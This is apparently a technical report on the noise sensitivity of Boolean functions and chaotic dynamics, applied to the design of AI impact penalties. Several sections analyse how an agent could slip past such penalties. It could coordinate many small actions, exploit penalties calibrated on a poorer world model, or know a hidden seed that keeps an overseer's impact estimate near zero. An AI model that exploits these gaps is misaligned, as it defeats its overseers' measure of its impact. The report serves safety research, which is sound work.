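In a majority of n bits, each influence is about √(2/(πn)), so the n squares add up to about 2/π, or 0.64, however large n is. Majority is therefore not noise sensitive, and in fact it is stable. With a million voters, the typical margin is around 1,000 votes. A record that gets 1% of the voters wrong contains 10,000 errors, but these fall on both sides and typically move the margin by only about 200 votes. Garban and Steif give the limiting probability that such errors change the winner as arccos(ρ)/π, which is 6% here.

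Recursive majority applies majority rule in stages. Voters form groups of three, each group's majority choice becomes one vote in a group of three at the next level, and so on for k levels. A voter can change the outcome only if the other two votes in the group disagree at every level, so each voter's influence is 2⁻ᵏ. The squared influences of all 3ᵏ voters add up to (3/4)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows, so the outcome is noise sensitive.

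Benjamini and colleagues note that if each input to a majority of three is wrong with a small probability p, the result is wrong with probability about 1.5p. The expansion of the majority of three gives an exact rule, derived here, that each level turns a correlation of ρ between the correct and actual votes into ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. If 1% of the voters at the bottom are wrong, the result at the top is wrong 26% of the time after ten levels and 48% after twenty. An ordinary majority of the same voters would be wrong 6% of the time in both cases.

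Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced the tribes outcome, which divides the bits into tribes of roughly log₂ n − log₂ log₂ n bits each. The outcome is +1 if at least one tribe is all +1. A bit matters only if every other bit in its tribe is +1 and no other tribe is all +1, which gives it an influence of order log n/n. The squared influences add up to order (log n)²/n, so this outcome is noise sensitive too.

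The table compares these outcomes at particular sizes. Its figures are calculated from the formulas above, with the number of tribes chosen to make both results equally likely.

| Outcome | Bits | Influence of one bit | Sum of squared influences | Chance that 1% errors change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 59,049 | 0.33% | 0.64 | 6% |
| Recursive majority, ten levels | 59,049 | 0.098% | 0.056 | 26% |
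| Tribes of 16 | 726,816 | 0.0015% | 0.00017 | 10% |
| Parity | 59,049 | 100% | 59,049 | 50% |

Garban and Steif ask in an exercise whether smaller influences always mean more sensitivity to noise. The table suggests they don't. Tribes has by far the smallest influences, but 1% errors disturb it much less than they disturb the recursive majority. A unanimous tribe of 16 has an 85% chance of staying unanimous under such errors, and this chance falls slowly as n grows because tribe size grows only with the logarithm of n. Noise sensitivity is defined in the limit of large n, and an outcome with nearly a million bits can still be far from that limit.

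Percolation is the example that made the subject famous. Each cell in a square sheet of hexagonal cells, n on each side, is open or closed with equal probability, and the outcome is whether a path of open cells crosses the sheet from left to right. Flipping an interior cell changes the outcome only if open paths connect it to the left and right sides and closed paths connect it to the top and bottom. Garban and Steif report that this has probability of about n^(−5/4). Over n² cells, the squares of these probabilities add up to about n^(−1/2), which goes to zero as n grows, so the crossing is noise sensitive.

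Here the theory also gives the amount of noise needed to make the crossing unpredictable. The expected number of cells that could change the outcome is about n² × n^(−5/4) = n^(3/4). The crossing should become unpredictable roughly when errors are likely to hit one of these cells, which happens at error rates of about n^(−3/4). Ahlberg, Hillairet and Toropova (2026), in *Noise sensitivity in last-passage percolation*, credit Garban, Gábor Pete and Schramm with proving that the change happens at that scale. On a sheet 1,000 cells wide, this is an error rate of about half a percent, up to a constant factor.

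All the noise-sensitive outcomes so far, apart from parity, are monotone. If a monotone family is noise sensitive, the sum of its squared influences tends to zero, so each influence does too. The record becomes useless because many small errors act together. A single small action rarely changes the result, so these monotone outcomes don't have the butterfly effects that cause trouble for impact penalties.

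Parity does contain such effects, and it is also the standard example of why the converse theorem needs monotonicity. Every bit has influence 1, so the sum of squared influences is n, the maximum. But all the weight is at degree n, and noise multiplies it by ρⁿ. Benjamini and colleagues mention a second exception, an outcome chosen by tossing a coin for each possible state of the world. Flipping a bit then changes the outcome about half the time, and a slightly wrong description of the world is still useless for predicting the outcome.

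Parity's sensitivity depends on what the agent knows about its own errors. If the agent knew that exactly six entries in its copy were wrong, it could compute the parity correctly, because an even number of errors leaves the parity unchanged. Benjamini and colleagues found that when the number of errors is fixed, an outcome is sensitive only if its weight disappears from the degrees close to n as well as from the low ones. Their squared-influence test still works there.

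An outcome can be stable without being monotone. One example is whether the number of runs (unbroken stretches of equal bits) in a string of n bits is above its median. Benjamini and colleagues observe that this is equivalent to a majority vote in which each pair of neighbouring bits counts as a vote for "different" or "same". These votes are independent. With 1% of the bits wrong, the answer changes about 9% of the time.

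The runs example shows that a penalty based on comparing forecasts can miss an effect whose direction is easy to discover, as with the lever at the dam (this argument is derived here). Flipping every bit in the string leaves the number of runs unchanged, so no single bit gives any information about the outcome, and every average effect is exactly zero. But an AI only has to look at a bit's two neighbours to know which way the bit affects the outcome.

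### Many small actions together

The influences of a balanced outcome, one with equal chances of +1 and −1, add up to at least 1, so at least one of its n bits has an influence of at least 1/n. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, by Kahn, Kalai and Linial, raises this bound to a constant times (log n)/n. The largest influence in tribes is of the same order, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The paper also proves that if no influence exceeds δ, the total is at least a constant times log(1/δ), so a balanced outcome whose influences are all small must depend on many bits.

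For an agent with a single action, log n/n is tiny. For an agent with many actions, a second result from Kahn and colleagues matters more. They showed that in every balanced outcome, the result almost always stays open until a certain vanishingly small share of the bits is set. This share is only slightly larger than 1/log n. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of result from fair coins to independent inputs with other probabilities.

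"Left open" means that whoever controls the set could produce either result if they knew all the other bits. Controlling one bit is enough for a parity, but the controller has to know all the others. For a monotone outcome, the controller doesn't need to know the other bits, because setting all the controlled bits to +1 is always the best way to get +1. The theorem therefore implies that a small, well-chosen set of actions can almost guarantee a monotone outcome, even though each action alone has little effect.

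Suppose an AI controls the 16 members of one tribe in the Tribes function. Each action has an average effect of 0.0015%, and the 16 effects add up to about 0.024%. But if the AI sets all 16 to +1, the outcome is certain, and if it sets them all to −1, the probability of that outcome is about 50%. The joint effect is about two thousand times the sum of the separate ones. An impact penalty that scores actions one at a time and adds up the scores would miss nearly all of it, so the penalty has to compare whole courses of action (this application to penalties is derived here).

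Noise sensitivity does not protect recursive majority against such schemes, even though small errors might be expected to spoil them. Lubetzky and Steif (2015), in *Strong Noise Sensitivity and Random Graphs*, consider a minimal set of voters that can force the result. The set is formed by taking two of the three branches at each split in the tree, down to the individual voters. In a tree of ten levels, it contains 1,024 of the 59,049 voters.

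Suppose an AI gets all of them to vote +1, and each of them then switches with probability 1%. At the first level, two inputs in a group are each +1 with probability q = 0.99, and the third is a coin flip. Their majority is +1 with probability q² + q(1 − q) = q. The same thing happens at every level, so the AI wins 99% of the time. With twenty levels it needs only 0.03% of the voters to do this, although a record of all the votes with 1% errors would give almost no information about the result. (The formula is Lubetzky and Steif's; this report derives its application to an agent.) An agent that coordinates its actions can therefore easily control an outcome that an observer finds almost impossible to predict.

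Lubetzky and Steif use the term "strong noise sensitivity" for outcomes where knowing such a set doesn't help. Tribes has this property for the result +1. As tribes get larger, errors almost always make any particular unanimous tribe lose its unanimity, so an AI would have to control several tribes.

*The influence of large coalitions* describes outcomes on which no coalition below a certain size has much more influence than its share of the population. A coalition's influence also depends on when it acts. The theorem of Kahn and colleagues concerns a coalition that acts after everyone else. Noga Alon and Moni Naor showed that when players move in turn and see all earlier moves, a vanishing share of them need not be able to control the result. An AI that has to act before the weather and the voters' moods are settled is often more like a player who moves in turn than a coalition that acts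 last.

### Stable outcomes and weighted votes

The stable outcomes above all involve some kind of vote, and a theorem supports this pattern for monotone outcomes. A weighted majority multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the total. With all the weight on one bit, it is a dictator. Benjamini and colleagues proved that weighted majorities are stable whatever the weights, even if the total has to pass a threshold other than zero. They bounded the probability that errors change the result by a constant times ε^(1/4), which Yuval Peres and Elchanan Mossel later improved to √ε.

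They also proved that a monotone family is noise sensitive exactly when its correlation with every weighted majority tends to zero. So if an imperfect record of the world helps to predict a monotone outcome, some scoring rule that adds up separate factors must also help to predict it. The theorem can fail without monotonicity. For example, the runs outcome is stable but has no correlation with any weighted majority, because flipping every bit reverses the vote but does not change the runs.

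Benjamini and colleagues used this connection in their own proof that percolation crossings are noise sensitive. They explore the sheet from the left side, examining only the cells or edges that open paths from that side lead to. This always determines whether there is a crossing, but on average they examine only a small share of the right half. The outcome therefore depends very little on which value is more common in the right half, and by symmetry the same is true of the left. A monotone outcome that correlates so little with majorities must have small influences.

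Among all balanced outcomes, a dictator is the most stable. Among those where no bit has a large influence, majority is the most stable, as the survey *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) explains. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves this result. So when no single factor dominates a balanced outcome, computing it from a record with 1% of the details wrong will give a different result from the true one at least about 6% of the time.

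### Beyond fair coins and yes-or-no answers

Many real causes are rare events, such as a spark or a mutation, and the squared-influence test can fail for them. Lubetzky and Steif give an example using random networks in which any two people have a small chance of being linked, and the chance shrinks as the network grows. The outcome is whether the network contains four people who are all linked to each other. Each possible link has so little influence that the squares add up to almost nothing, so the outcome passes the test, but it isn't noise sensitive. A group of four depends on only six links, and if each link disappears with probability 1%, all six survive 94% of the time. There are also monotone outcomes with rare inputs that are noise sensitive but don't pass the test.

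*Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (Caravenna and Donadini, 2025) extends the theory from bits to independent inputs of almost any kind and outcomes that can be any number. An input's influence becomes the average absolute difference between the outcome and its expected value given all the other inputs. The outcome is noise sensitive if the sum of the squared influences tends to zero and extreme values of single inputs don't dominate.

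They apply this to a model of long molecules in a disordered medium. A quantity that the disorder fully determines at every finite size becomes statistically independent of that disorder in the limit of large scales. *Noise Sensitivity Governed by Continuous-Time Random Walks on the Symmetric Group* (2026) extends the definition to outcomes that depend on the order of a list, with random reshuffling as the noise.

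Ahlberg and colleagues proved a version for numerical outcomes with an explicit bound. In the notation used here, and for fair bits, the correlation between the outcome in the true world and in the noisy copy is at most

(sum of squared influences / variance of the outcome)^(ε/(1 − ε)).

The bound is weak at low error rates. For the recursive majority with ten levels and 1% errors, it is 0.97, while the true correlation is 0.47. The bound is still strong enough to settle cases that earlier methods couldn't.

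Their main case is a grid of random weights. A path goes from one corner to the opposite corner in n steps up and n steps right, in any order, and the outcome is the largest total weight along any such path. A weight matters only if it lies on the best path. That path strays about n^(2/3) from the diagonal, so it stays in a band of roughly n^(5/3) sites, each of which is on the path with probability about n^(−2/3). The squares of these probabilities add up to about n^(1/3). The variance of the best total is much larger, about n^(2/3), so the best total is noise sensitive.

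The total is also very easy to predict in relative terms. It grows in proportion to n but typically varies by only about n^(1/3). For n = 1,000,000, the total is on the order of a million and varies by on the order of 100, so someone who has never seen the weights can forecast it to within about 0.01%. A slightly wrong record of all the weights hardly improves that forecast. Whether noise sensitivity matters for a numerical outcome, such as a death toll, therefore depends on whether the unpredictable variation is large enough to care about.

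## How much of its own effect an agent can foresee

An agent can foresee its effect on an outcome without being able to predict the outcome. A voter who has seen no polls can't predict who will win, but knows that a vote for Alice can only help her. Noise sensitivity concerns how well an imperfect record predicts the outcome, but a penalty that compares forecasts depends on how well the record predicts the difference that one action makes.

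### From the record to the effect

Suppose the agent chooses xᵢ and has a copy y of all the other bits, which it knows with correlation ρ. Its realised effect Dᵢf follows from the Fourier–Walsh expansion by a simple rule. Terms without xᵢ are the same whatever the agent does, so they drop out. Terms with xᵢ lose that factor and keep the rest. For the first voter in a majority of three, ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ becomes

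D₁f = ½ − ½x₂x₃,

which is 0 when the other two agree and 1 when they disagree.

The agent has only the copies of x₂ and x₃. Its best estimate of their product is ρ² times the product of the copies, so its foreseeable effect is ½ − ½ρ²y₂y₃. If 10% of the record is wrong, ρ is 0.8. The foreseeable effect is then 0.18 when the recorded votes agree and 0.82 when they disagree. (0.18 is the chance that exactly one of the two entries is wrong.)

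In general, a term with |S| bits shrinks by a factor of ρ^(|S|−1). The exponent is one less than the number of bits because the agent knows its own action. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish when we square the estimate and average over all records. This leaves

noisy influence of bit i = Σ ρ^(2(|S|−1)) c_S², summed over all sets S that contain i.

O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* defines the same quantity, called the stable influence, with a parameter that equals ρ² in the notation used here. This report derives the use of stable influence as a measure of what an agent can foresee.

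The square can be interpreted using two worlds drawn independently from those that fit the agent's record. Each matches the record with correlation ρ, so they match each other with correlation ρ². The noisy influence is the probability that the action changes the outcome in the same direction in both worlds, minus the probability that it changes it in opposite directions in the two. So an action's effect is foreseeable to the extent that it is the same across all the worlds the agent can't tell apart.

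At ρ = 0, only the term with xᵢ alone remains, so the noisy influence equals the square of the average effect. At ρ = 1, all the terms remain, and the noisy influence equals the ordinary influence. For a voter in a majority of three, the noisy influence is ¼ + ¼ρ⁴, which rises from ¼ at ρ = 0 to ½ at ρ = 1.

### What better knowledge does to a penalty

A penalty that compares forecasts equals the size of the agent's foreseeable effect. Averaged over all the records the agent might have, this penalty equals the size of the average effect when the agent knows nothing and the influence when it knows everything. A penalty that forecasts the difference equals the influence on average, whatever the agent knows. The average penalty from comparing forecasts therefore approaches the average penalty from forecasting the difference as the agent's knowledge improves (derived here). It never falls as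 knowledge improves, because a worse record is a blurred version of a better one, and blurring can only make opposite effects cancel.

If the outcome is monotone, there are no opposite effects to cancel, so the average charge equals the agent's influence however much the agent knows. Better knowledge only changes how the charge varies from case to case. For a voter in a majority of three with no record of the other votes, the charge is 0.5 every time. If the voter has a record that gets each vote wrong 10% of the time, the charge is 0.18 half the time and 0.82 the other half.

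The table gives the average charge for three outcomes. The first is the unlabelled lever at the dam, which is a parity of two bits.

| Share of the record that is wrong | Lever at the dam | Parity of 101 bits | Majority of 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.5 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
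| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |

With a 5% error rate, ρ is 0.9, and the foreseeable effect on the parity is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The agent reverses the outcome every time it changes its action, but its forecasts for the two actions differ by only 0.003 percentage points. The foreseeable effect depends mainly on the expected number of errors among the other hundred bits. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces that number from five to one half and raises the effect to 0.37, a nearly 14,000-fold increase.

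This could mislead designers. Suppose a penalty adds up one term for each of 10,000 outcomes, and each outcome is the parity of 101 bits, one of which is the agent's action. In testing, the agent's world model gets 5% of the details wrong, the terms for the action total about 0.3, and the designers choose the weight μ accordingly. Later the model improves until it gets only 0.1% of the details wrong, and the total for the same action rises to about 8,200. Arbital's warning about penalties that work in training and fail after deployment was about forecasting the difference, but it also applies to comparing forecasts, because the penalty can fail once the agent is better informed.

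Whether the higher penalty is a mistake is debatable. It seems right for the lever, since an agent that has read the setting is deciding whether to flood the valley. An agent that knows all hundred other bits of the parity is also deciding the outcome, but it can't avoid doing so, because it foresees the result of every option, including doing nothing. The penalty is then the same for an agent that picks its breakfast in order to elect Alice and for one that knows how its breakfast will affect the election but ignores this when choosing.

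The designers could instead calculate the two forecasts from a deliberately poor record. This would keep the penalty for butterfly effects small, but it works only if the agent also plans with the poor record. An agent that plans with a perfect record can fix the parity of 101 bits for a penalty of 0.00003, so the penalty has to be calculated from everything the agent knows.

### How many actions can matter to one outcome

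An agent with good but imperfect knowledge can have a large foreseeable effect on a given outcome through only a limited number of its possible actions. To see why, add up the noisy influences of all the bits. A set S of k bits contributes to k of them, so with r = ρ² the total is

Σ k r^(k−1) c_S².

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* bounds this with a short argument. The smallest of the k numbers 1, r, r², …, r^(k−1) is the last one, so k copies of it add up to no more than all k numbers together. Their sum is less than 1/(1 − r). The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the total noisy influence is at most 1/(1 − ρ²). The number of bits with a noisy influence of θ or more is therefore at most

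1/(θ(1 − ρ²)).

For θ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, at most 526 bits can have a noisy influence of θ or more, whether the world has a thousand bits or a billion. A noisy influence of 0.01 corresponds to a typical foreseeable effect of ten percentage points on the outcome's probability. The true maximum is lower, because when r = 0.81, k r^(k−1) peaks at about 2.15, at k = 5, so at most 215 bits can qualify.

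The limit rises as knowledge improves. With 1% errors, the formula gives a limit of about 2,500 bits. With perfect knowledge there is no limit, because every bit of a parity has influence 1, however many bits there are.

A similar bound, derived here, holds for each individual record, so even a lucky record can't give an agent thousands of separately decisive actions. Given the record, each bit still has a variance of 1 − ρ². Bit i alone contributes (1 − ρ²) times the square of its foreseeable effect to the outcome's variance. Because the errors are independent, these contributions add up to no more than the outcome's total variance, which is at most 1. The squared foreseeable effects therefore add up to at most 1/(1 − ρ²). If the record nearly settles the outcome, little variance is left, and the foreseeable effects are smaller still.

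The bound is less reassuring for a penalty that covers many outcomes. Each outcome could be foreseeably affected by a different set of up to 526 actions, so a million outcomes would allow up to 526 million such pairs of actions and outcomes. The bound also applies only to the effects of individual actions, so it doesn't limit what an agent can do by coordinating several.

Lecture notes and papers in this field call an outcome quasirandom if no bit has a large noisy influence. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* lists both majority and large parities as standard examples, even though flipping one bit rarely changes a majority and always changes a parity. A penalty that compares forecasts treats the two alike until the record is accurate enough to reveal the parity.

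The same notes describe a test that can detect a bit with a large noisy influence without examining the bits one by one. It compares the outcome on a random input with the outcome on a noisy copy of that input with correlation ρ. At ρ ≈ 0.71, the two outcomes agree 85% of the time for a dictator, an outcome determined by a single bit. They agree at most about 75% of the time for a quasirandom outcome, one with no large noisy influences, if it reverses when every bit is flipped. So if an outcome with that symmetry shows 80% agreement, at least one bit must have a substantial noisy influence. A lower rate doesn't rule out such a bit. A parity of three bits agrees only 68% of the time, although each of its bits has a noisy influence of ¼ at that ρ.

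### Outcomes that stay open until the end

So far the agent has had a complete record with scattered errors. It could instead know some details exactly and others not at all. If it knows each of the other bits with probability q, it knows a product of |S| − 1 bits with probability q^(|S|−1) and otherwise has no information about it. The mean square of its foreseeable effect is then Σ q^(|S|−1) c_S², which is the noisy influence with ρ² = q (derived here). By this measure, an agent that knows a random 81% of the details exactly can foresee as much of its effect as one that has a complete record with 5% errors.

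The average charge can still differ. For the parity of 101 bits, the agent with the complete record always foresees an effect of size 0.00003. The other agent nearly always foresees nothing, but about once in 1.4 billion cases it knows all hundred bits and foresees the whole effect.

An outcome often remains open even when an agent knows most of the details exactly. Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai conjectured a precise version of this, called "It ain't over till it's over", while studying how unpredictable elections can be. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved it in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*. In their theorem, each bit is revealed with probability q, where q is less than 1. For every α > 0 there are positive numbers δ and τ such that, if no bit has an influence above τ on a balanced outcome, the expected outcome given the revealed bits comes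 within δ of +1 or −1 with probability at most α. Neither δ nor τ depends on the number of bits.

The condition on influences is necessary. If 90% of the bits are revealed, a dictator's outcome is completely settled 90% of the time.

For small α, δ can be about α^(q/(1−q)), and majority shows that this can't be much improved. In a large majority vote with half the votes revealed, the leader has at least a 99% chance of winning in only 2% of cases. With 90% of the votes revealed this happens in 44% of cases, and with 99% revealed in 82%. (These percentages come from the normal approximation to the vote count.)

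The proof treats each bit as +1, −1 or hidden. Mossel and his coauthors show that a slightly smoothed function with small influences behaves almost the same way whatever kind of independent inputs it receives. They can therefore replace the three-state inputs with fair coin flips, for which a suitable bound was already known.

An outcome can be open even when no single action is likely to change it. In a vote among a million people, a single vote is still very unlikely to decide the result when 10% of the votes are hidden. But the hidden bits can together decide any outcome that the revealed bits leave open, because some setting of them gives +1 and another gives −1. So an agent that controls a random 1% of the bits, and acts after seeing all the others, can almost always choose the result of a balanced outcome whose influences are all small enough (derived here). The small coalitions that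 Kahn and colleagues found had to be well chosen, but a random coalition is enough if its share of the bits doesn't shrink as the number of bits grows.

The forum post *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* suggests that the facts people care about are rarely like parities. It offers prize money for a description of the functions that, like majority and unlike parity, remain predictable when some of their inputs are missing. Such functions matter because different people observe different data, so they can agree about a feature of the world only if it doesn't depend on every detail. For example, a child can learn the word "apple" without seeing exactly what its parents see.

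This argument supports describing outcomes in ordinary human terms, but it doesn't make them foreseeable. People agree on who won an election because they look at the world after the count. The winner is insensitive to the details of that later world, and may still be extremely sensitive to the details of the world at breakfast. The post also argues that the vast majority of functions are highly sensitive. A calculation with noisy influence agrees. If a coin toss fixes the outcome separately for each state of n bits, a bit's expected noisy influence is

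½ ((1 + ρ²)/2)^(n−1).

For 101 bits and 5% errors this is about 0.00002, although the expected influence is ½.

### Noise between the decision and the result

Errors can also occur when an agent carries out its decision. Suppose an agent chooses a whole string of bits to maximise a utility u, and the environment then flips each bit with probability ε. The agent should maximise the average of u over the possible results. As with errors in a record, averaging multiplies every term with k bits by ρᵏ. The exponent is k rather than k − 1 because the agent's own bits are unreliable too.

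The result is a smoothed version of u. Each smoothed value is an average of the values of u around it, so unless u is constant, the smoothed version has a lower maximum and a higher minimum. Smoothing multiplies the weight at degree k by ρ²ᵏ, so an agent could ignore the high-degree terms and lose little.

Smoothing can change which plan is best. Suppose an agent fills cells on a grid with three rows and five columns. It scores 1 if at least one row is complete from left to right, and loses 0.01 for each cell it chooses to fill. Without noise, the best plan is to fill one row. If each cell flips with probability 5%, a single row stays complete only 77% of the time. With two rows, at least one stays complete 95% of the time, and with three rows, 99%. After subtracting the penalty for filled cells, the plans score about 0.72, 0.85 and 0.84, so the agent should fill two rows. Noise favours plans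 that still work when some of their parts fail. It also makes a parity-like outcome hard to steer by setting all its bits, because a single flipped bit reverses the result.

To learn which outcomes are parity-like, one could try to estimate the weight at each degree by simulation. The obvious method, which estimates each coefficient from random inputs and adds up the squares, is biased upward because squaring makes the random errors positive. For example, a parity of 15 bits has no weight at degree 7, but there are 6,435 sets of seven bits, and with 10,000 samples each set adds about 0.0001 to the estimate. The total is about 0.64, which would wrongly suggest that most of the weight is at degree 7.

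Another method measures how strongly the outcome correlates with its noisy copy at several values of ρ, then solves for the weights. It needs far fewer coefficients, but small measurement errors can produce large errors in the weights because the contributions of neighboring degrees can be hard to distinguish. For example, the contributions of degrees 14 and 15 are proportional to ρ¹⁴ and ρ¹⁵, which never differ by more than about 0.025.

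An agent can calculate a penalty without the weights, though. To estimate the square of its foreseeable effect, it can draw two worlds independently from those that fit its record, calculate what its action would change in each, and multiply the results. The average of many such products has no systematic error, because the two draws are independent. A penalty based on these products would avoid the earlier problem of sampling errors looking like butterfly effects, because the estimates for a harmless action would scatter on both sides of zero and cancel over many actions (derived here).

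### Missing information and missing computing power

These formulas assume that the agent can calculate its best estimate, which means averaging over all the worlds that fit its record. With 101 bits, up to 2¹⁰¹ worlds can fit. A parity has a shortcut, but in general an agent may not have time for the calculation even if its record contains all the information it needs.

Parity requires complete information but hardly any computation, and cryptography provides examples of the opposite. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into a much longer string that no feasible algorithm can tell apart from coin flips. The argument below assumes, as much of modern encryption does, that such generators exist. Their existence would imply P ≠ NP.

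Suppose such a generator produces a million details of the world, and the outcome is the agent's action multiplied by each of the first hundred. The agent has a record of all the details with a 5% error rate, and knows how the generator works but not its seed. If the details were real coin flips, the foreseeable effect would be 0.00003, and more computing power would not increase it.

An agent with the generator and unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep the one whose output matches 95% of the record. A wrong seed's output should match only about half of it. The agent would then know every detail and could foresee its effect exactly. The record already contained this information, spread over a million entries.

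For an agent with realistic computing power, the generator is no easier to deal with than coin flips. Suppose some feasible agent could predict the product of the first hundred details noticeably better than it could for coin flips. Then anyone could use that agent to recognise the generator's output. They would take a string, corrupt 5% of it, show it to the agent and compare the agent's prediction with the real product. The agent would be right more often for strings from the generator, so this procedure would distinguish them from coin flips, which by definition no feasible algorithm can do. (The example and its application to penalties are derived here.)

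The two kinds of ignorance can affect penalties differently. If the agent compares its own forecasts, its impact is 0.00003 with either coin flips or the generator. Armstrong and Levinstein's detectability measure uses an ideal reasoner instead. Given the same record, that reasoner would find an impact of 0.00003 with coin flips and 1 with the generator.

An agent that lacks information needs better instruments, and the effect it can foresee grows smoothly as its error rate falls. If it lacks computing power instead, a new algorithm might be enough. For example, many ordinary random-number generators are not secure enough for cryptography, and an agent that worked out the seed of one would suddenly foresee every effect the generator had hidden. Its penalty could then jump from almost nothing to the maximum without any new observations.

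An agent might also know the seed from the start, perhaps because it chose the seed. It could then foresee its effect exactly, while an overseer with the same record but not the seed would calculate an impact close to zero.

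## How chaotic dynamics make an outcome sensitive

The function f has so far stood for everything that happens between an action and its outcome. In a physical system, f comes from applying the same law of motion again and again. If F moves the state of the world one step forward and g reads a yes-or-no fact at the end, then the outcome after t steps is

f(x) = g(F(F(… F(x) …))), with F applied t times.

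Both F and g can be simple. For example, g might only indicate whether a ball is on the left half of a table. But f usually becomes more complicated with every step, and whether an agent can foresee its own effect on the outcome depends on how that happens.

### Billiards and pinball

Suppose identical, frictionless billiard balls lie evenly spaced in a straight line, and a player shoots the first one along the line with a tiny error in the angle. The first ball hits the second slightly off centre, so the second leaves at a larger angle to the line, and the third at a larger one still. If the balls are far apart compared with their size, each collision multiplies the error by roughly the spacing divided by a ball's diameter. With a spacing of ten diameters, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to about one degree in six collisions.

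Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, did a similar calculation for an idealized pinball machine, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have radius R = 2 cm and stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, the ball hits the disk at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, it is at least (2L/R) × d = 5d away from where it would have been.

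Twelve bounces multiply the shift by 5¹², or about 244 million. A shift the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might miss a disk that it would otherwise have hit in the middle. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than twelve bounces, because quantum mechanics rules out preparing its position and velocity precisely enough. Before that point, measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. How much such limits on prediction would constrain a very capable AI is a separate and disputed question.

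Exponential growth of an error doesn't by itself make an outcome unpredictable. If a biologist's count of 1,000 cells is off by 1%, and the cells double every hour, the error grows from 10 cells to 10,240 in ten hours. But the forecast is still off by only 1%, because the population has grown by the same factor. The pinball's position becomes unpredictable because the error in it grows while the board stays the same size.

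A coarse outcome, such as whether the ball hits the left-hand disk on its tenth bounce, divides the starting positions into alternating bands of "yes" and "no". Each bounce makes the bands at least five times narrower, so by the tenth they are only a few nanometres wide. The question is as simple as it was for the first bounce, but the answer now depends on the starting position in an extremely complicated way.

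### Reading ever later digits

The doubling map is a chaotic system simple enough that we can work out these bands exactly. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. The outcome at step t is whether the number at that step is at least ½. This depends only on that number's first binary digit, which is digit t + 1 of the starting number.

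As a function of the digits of the initial state, the outcome at each step is a dictator, meaning that a single digit determines it, but that digit is different at each step. Digits that were far too small to matter at the beginning each determine a later outcome. An observer who measured only the first 40 digits can predict 40 outcomes but has no information about the next one.

A physical action is more like a small push than a change to a single digit. Suppose an agent adds a small amount δ to the starting number, with numbers pushed past 1 starting again from 0. If every starting number is equally likely, the push changes the outcome at step t with probability

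2^(t+1) × δ, as long as this is at most 1.

A push of one billionth has a 0.2% probability of changing the outcome after 20 steps and a 54% probability after 28. Exactly half of the changes turn a no into a yes and half turn a yes into a no, because a uniformly random number is still uniformly random after the push. So for an agent that knows nothing about the starting number, the average effect is zero at every step, even though the influence doubles with each step until it is close to 1.

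An agent that knows the first 40 digits is in a different position. Up to step 39, it knows what the outcome would be without the push. If that outcome is "no", the push can only change it to "yes", so the agent knows the direction of any change. A penalty that compares forecasts then charges it, on average, the full influence of the push. From step 40 on, the agent gives "yes" a probability of exactly 50% with or without the push, and the charge is zero. (These results are derived here.)

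From about step 28 to step 39, the push has a large effect that the agent can foresee. Before that, the push rarely has a large effect, and afterwards it has a butterfly effect that the agent can't foresee. Measuring ten more binary digits, or about a thousand times more precisely, makes this period ten steps longer.

Only one starting detail matters at a time in the doubling map, which is unusual because most chaotic systems combine details. In one of the simplest examples, each later bit is the parity of a set of starting bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even.

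### Rule 90

Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Each cell is +1 or −1, and at each step it becomes the product of its left and right neighbours. If the cells are written as 0s and 1s instead, each becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

After one step, a cell is the product of two starting cells, one on each side. After two steps it is

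(x₋₂x₀)(x₀x₂) = x₋₂x₂,

because x₀ appears twice and x₀² = 1. In general, a starting cell matters only if an odd number of routes lead from it to the cell being read. After three steps a cell is the parity of four starting cells, after seven steps of eight, and after 63 steps of 64. At step 64, nearly all the routes pair up and cancel, and the cell is the parity of just two starting cells, 64 places to either side. The number of starting cells involved is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of the step number. 63 is 111111 in binary, and 64 is 1000000.

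Suppose an agent chooses one of the starting cells that matter and has a record of the others in which 5% of the entries are wrong, so ρ = 0.9. To predict its effect at step 63, the agent needs to know the product of 63 other cells. Its foreseeable effect is then 0.9⁶³, or about 0.001, so the effect is almost completely hidden. At step 64 it needs to know only one other cell, and the foreseeable effect is back to 0.9 (derived here).

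The influence of the agent's cell on the cell being read is 1 at both steps. An agent that flips a starting cell can also work out exactly which cells this will change without knowing any of the other starting values. The flip changes 64 cells at step 63 and two at step 64. The agent needs the other starting values only to predict the direction of each change.

Rule 90 is a counterexample to the idea that uncertainty about the past always hides more of an agent's influence as time goes on. But it is a very special system, and we shouldn't expect such neat cancellation in the weather.

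### Noise at every step

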